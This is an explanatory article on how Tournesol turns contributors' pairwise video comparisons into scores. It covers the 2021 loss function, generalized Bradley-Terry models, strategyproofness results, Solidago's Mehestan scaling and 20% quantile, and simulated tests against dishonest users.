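Hoang and colleagues hoped to make Tournesol fully decentralised. Many contributors' devices would hold copies of the data and calculate the scores together, and the results would remain sound even if some devices misbehaved. They also hoped that Tournesol would no longer be a single point of failure for private data, and asked how much of its mission it could achieve without transferring any private information. These aims are hard to combine, because copying private ratings to strangers' devices would expose those ratings unless the system could calculate scores from encrypted or otherwise disguised data.

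None of this had happened by August 2023, when one server with four processor cores did all the work and needed 40 minutes to update the scores. Tournesol's managers still kept the list of trusted domains by hand, although Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues wanted to find a secure way for the community to govern it. Their plans for decentralisation had become more modest. They proposed sharing the calculations among contributors' computers, which would reduce the server's load and let people check its results without having to trust it. The September 2024 version still lists this as future work. In the meantime, outsiders can inspect the code and the public data, but if their results differ from the official scores, they can't tell whether private ratings or a server fault caused the difference.

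## How comparisons become scores

A slider position records how two videos compare in one person's opinion. To recommend anything, Tournesol has to work out what each contributor thinks of each video, and then what the contributors think together. In 2021 a single calculation did both, separately for each criterion. Hoang and colleagues defined a loss, a number that measures how badly a set of scores fits the data, and a computer searched for the individual and global scores that made it as small as possible:

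Loss = Σ ℓ(*t*, *r*) + λ Σ *w* |θ − ρ| + νλ Σ ρ²

The first sum runs over every comparison by a verified contributor. Here *t* is the contributor's individual score for the first video minus their score for the second, *r* is the slider position rescaled to between −1 and 1, and ℓ is a penalty for scores that are inconsistent with the slider position.

The second sum penalizes the distance between each individual score θ and the video's global score ρ. This pulls the global score towards the contributors' scores. It also pulls each contributor's scores towards the global ones, which helps when someone has made only a few comparisons. The third sum pulls every global score towards zero, so a video needs support from several people to score highly.

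The settings λ and ν control the strength of these pulls, and both were 1 in 2021. The ranking of videos was sensitive to these settings, but Hoang and colleagues expected the sensitivity to fade once there were many very active contributors and each global score was a median.

The weight *w* is *R*/(3 + *R*), where *R* is the number of times the contributor has compared the video. Three comparisons therefore give half of the maximum influence, and nine give three quarters.

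### How much one person can move a score

Suppose three contributors have each compared a video three times, so each has a weight of 0.5, and their individual scores for it are 2, 2 and −5. The example keeps these scores fixed for simplicity, although the real calculation adjusts them too. The first two contributors pull the global score, ρ, up with a combined force of 1, the third pulls it down with a force of 0.5, and the last term pulls it towards zero with a force of 2ρ. The forces balance when 1 − 0.5 = 2ρ, which gives a global score of 0.25.

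If the third contributor's score drops from −5 to −500, the downward force is still 0.5 and the global score stays at 0.25. The plain average would fall from −0.33 to about −165. Without the third contributor, the global score would be 0.5, so this person can lower it by at most 0.25.

The pull towards zero limits praise in the same way. With these weights, eight contributors would all have to give a video a score of 2 before its global score reached 2. A few enthusiasts therefore can't push an obscure video to the top, but an excellent video with a small audience will get a mediocre score.

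Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force". They took it from *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), where each voter pulls a point towards their preferred position with one unit of force in total, however many coordinates the point has. On Tournesol, the limit applies to each video separately. Someone who compares 500 videos nine times each pulls on each of them with a force of 0.75, so very active people still have far more influence on the overall ranking than occasional visitors.

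### Reading the slider

The white paper bases the penalty ℓ on the Bradley-Terry model, which infers scores from the outcomes of pairwise contests, as chess ratings do. In this model, a video scored one point above another is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to win the comparison as to lose it. The penalty is ℓ(*t*, *r*) = ln(1 + exp(*tr*)).

The white paper's description of *r* contradicts its formula. According to the text, *r* = 1 means the first video is better. But in the formula, the penalty at *r* = 1 shrinks as *t* falls, which favours the second video. The formula matches the slider, where 100 means the right-hand video is far better, so the mistake is probably in the text.

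A bigger problem is that the model is designed for a winner and a loser, while a slider also allows positions in between. If a contributor centres the slider to show that two videos are equally good, *r* is 0 and the penalty is ln 2 whatever the scores are, so, as Hoang and colleagues point out, the answer has no effect. At any other position, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between the videos grows. With the slider at 60, just as at 100, only the pull of the global scores keeps the gap from growing without limit.

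This can give a video a higher score when a contributor prefers it less strongly. Suppose an unverified contributor compares one video with nine others, and all ten have a global score of zero. If the contributor moves the slider all the way in the video's favour each time, the formula gives the video an individual score of about 2.4. If they move it only halfway each time, the score is about 3.2. The halfway ratings produce a higher score because their effect fades more slowly as the gap between the videos' scores grows.

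Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. Their model starts from an assumption about where people put the slider when two videos are equally good, and Tournesol's version assumes that every position is equally likely. If one video is better by θ points, the model multiplies the probability of each position *r* by exp(*r*θ), with *r* now positive on the better video's side, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The gap θ that best fits a single answer *r* satisfies coth θ − 1/θ = *r*.

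| Slider position, from centre (0) to one end (1) | Gap that fits best |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | unlimited |

A centred slider fits equal scores best, and a moderate answer fits a moderate gap between the two videos' scores. Only an answer at the very end of the slider favours an unlimited gap, so the model assumes in advance that scores lie fairly close to zero. With Tournesol's settings, a contributor whose only comparison is completely one-sided gets a gap of about 10.

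Fageot and colleagues proved that changing answers in a video's favour always raises its score, so the reversal described above cannot happen. They also proved a limit on how far changing one comparison can move a contributor's scores. With Tournesol's settings, that limit is about 280 points, which gives little protection when a completely one-sided answer creates a gap of 10. The later steps have to protect everyone else by limiting each contributor's effect on the global scores.

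The same model can also use ratings of single videos. *The Benefits of Diversity* treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video, whose score the algorithm learns along with the others. In one simulation with 100 items, a comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating. When users could spend the most effort, the match with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either method alone and over 0.9 with a mix. However, the simulated users could rate the same item hundreds of times and give an independent answer each time, which real people can't do.

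### Whether lying pays

The three-person example also shows why limiting each contributor's pull discourages lying. When the other two scores are both 2, the third contributor can move the global score anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Reporting an honest score of −5 produces 0.25, and reporting an honest score of 0.6 produces 0.6. In neither case would a false score bring the global score closer to their honest one.

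Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, extended this reasoning to Licchavi, the framework behind the 2021 algorithm. They call a system strategyproof if a user who answers enough questions honestly can get the result about as close to their preference as they could by lying. They proved that Licchavi is strategyproof if it can learn each score separately and enough honest answers reveal what a user really thinks. They also proved that it has no such guarantee in general. For any factor, however large, there is a case where lying gets the result closer to the user's preference by more than that factor.

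Tournesol doesn't meet the first condition, because every comparison links two scores. Suppose most contributors have compared two lectures and prefer the second. Someone who wants the second to score higher could exaggerate the merits of the first. As the first lecture's global score rises, it raises other contributors' individual scores for that lecture, and their comparisons then raise the second lecture's score to keep it ahead. The white paper says that the theorem "does not quite apply" and claims only "a reasonable amount" of strategyproofness.

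Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that no single user can move the result far in a system with many users. They also derive a limit on how much a user can gain by lying, which depends on how strongly pulling one score affects the others. They left part of that derivation for later work, and nobody seems to have calculated the limit for Tournesol's data. In their experiment, they used Licchavi to train a language model on the tweets of 100 users. The model predicted the next word about as well as a standard method did, but they did not test whether a user could gain by lying.

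### What Solidago changed

Solidago breaks the calculation into steps. After setting trust and voting rights, it calculates each contributor's scores from that person's comparisons alone, using the generalized Bradley-Terry model. The global scores no longer influence the individual ones at this stage, which blocks the method used by the liar in the lecture example. However, a newcomer's scores then rest on very little data. Hoang and colleagues had defended the shared calculation by arguing that estimating each person's scores separately is less accurate.

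Because each contributor's scores are calculated separately, each contributor ends up with a personal scale. This problem was already visible in 2021, when some contributors used the slider cautiously and others used its extremes. Solidago corrects for it with an adapted version of Mehestan, the voting algorithm of Allouah and colleagues. In an example from their paper, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter gives the first three items −3, −2 and 0, and another gives the last three 0, 4 and 6. Averaging each item's scores produces −3, −1, 2 and 6, so the gap between the last two items becomes the largest, although their true gap is tied for the smallest.

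Mehestan uses the two items that both voters scored. The first voter puts them 2 points apart and the second puts them 4 apart, so Mehestan halves the second voter's scores. It then subtracts 2 from each of them so that the shared items match, which gives combined scores of −3, −2, 0 and 1. These are the true scores minus 1, and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

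Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan recovers a unanimous opinion if enough people vote and every two voters have scored at least two items in common, with each voter giving those items different scores.

Most Tournesol contributors have compared too few videos to have two in common with every other contributor. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues therefore take the 100 contributors who have compared the most videos, among those with a trust score of at least 0.1, and fit everyone else's scale to theirs. This is practical, but Allouah and colleagues warn that methods built on a reference group often lose the limit on each voter's influence that Mehestan guarantees, because scores can jump when the group's membership changes. The trust requirement is also low enough that a single vouch can meet it, so an attacker with one careless friend could join the reference group by comparing enough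 videos.

Videos that nobody has compared get a score of zero by default. Contributors mostly choose good videos, so a zero in the middle of their scores would make an unknown video look as good as a typical rated one. Solidago next shifts the scale so that about 15% of rated videos fall below zero. This assumes that a random YouTube video is worse than 85% of the videos on Tournesol, which is plausible, but the paper gives no measurement for the 85% figure.

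Finally, Solidago combines the contributors' scores. The method resembles the one from 2021, with a limited pull from each person and a pull towards zero, and one full vote can move a global score by at most about 10 points near the middle of the displayed scale from −100 to 100. Contributors whose scores are very uncertain pull less. The main difference is that Solidago aims for the 20% quantile, the value that a fifth of the votes lie below, where the 2021 algorithm aimed for the median. (The formula printed in *Solidago* would give the 80% quantile, because it swaps the upward and downward forces, but the text clearly intends 20%.)

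The 20% quantile is meant to favour consensus. Suppose 100 contributors with full votes score a video, and 70 of them give it 1 while 30 give it −1. The displayed score would be 71 under the median, but it is −71 under the 20% quantile. A video that all 100 find fairly good therefore beats one that most people love and a sizeable minority considers harmful, which is a sensible priority for a site where divisive content is a concern. But the 20% quantile also makes sabotage easier, because an attacker can sink a popular video with somewhat more than a fifth of the votes on it, instead of the roughly half needed under the median.

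Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the documentation for the scoring software, still lists the 15% and 20% settings as defaults.

### Testing the new system

Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities, where they knew the true scores. Each video had two numerical features, and honest users' tastes for those features varied around a shared average. Dishonest users had exactly the opposite of the average taste and vouched for one another. Some users preferred to compare good videos. The researchers ran each setting with 100 random seeds and measured the correlation between Solidago's global scores and the true ones.

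The results show a trade-off between resilience and accuracy. When each vote had only a small effect, the correlation seems to have stayed positive even with a dishonest majority. This was possible because the email check had identified some of the simulated users as honest. When most users were honest, a larger effect per vote gave more accurate scores. Users' preference for comparing good videos also reduced accuracy, especially when the limits on each vote's effect were so tight that Mehestan could barely adjust anyone's scale.

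These tests were fairly favorable to Solidago. Everyone who passed the simulated email check was honest, and the simulated comparisons came from the same family of models that Solidago uses to interpret them. The attackers followed a fixed rule and did not look for weaknesses such as the reference group or the 20% quantile.

There is less evidence from the real site. Several active contributors told Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues that the new system interpreted their comparisons much better than the old one, but the team did not collect feedback systematically. A simple test would be to show contributors pairs of videos they had not yet compared and check how often their individual scores predicted their answers.

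### Scoring videos that nobody has compared

Since contributors can compare only a tiny fraction of YouTube, Hoang and colleagues hoped that Tournesol would eventually estimate scores for other videos from their channels, descriptions or captions. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, studied how to do this without losing monotonicity. An algorithm is monotone if a video's score never falls when someone changes an answer in its favour, or adds a comparison that it wins by the largest possible margin. (A narrow win can still reasonably lower a score, if the rival is so poor that the video should have won easily.)

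Even a simple algorithm can break this rule. Suppose it scores each video by multiplying the video's length by a number learned from comparisons, which starts at 0. Video A lasts one minute and video B lasts two. A contributor prefers A, the shorter video, so the algorithm lowers the number to −1. A's score falls from 0 to −1 and B's falls to −2. Although the contributor preferred A, it now ranks below any video whose score is still 0. Contributors who notice this have a reason to withhold honest answers or give tactical ones.

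Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if each score is the sum of a channel part and a video part. When two videos come from the same channel, the channel part cancels out and the comparison affects only the video parts. When they come from different channels, a win also raises the channel part of the winner's score, which raises the scores of videos from that channel that nobody has compared. In simulations with 20 items in 10 groups, this model reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

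The method has an obvious weakness on a site where manipulation is expected, because a channel could build a reputation with good lectures and then use it to promote a misleading video that no contributor has seen yet. The proof covers categories such as channels much better than it covers captions. An algorithm would normally turn each caption into a list of numbers. When Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues tried random lists, the condition that guarantees monotonicity usually failed if there were many more items than numbers in each list.
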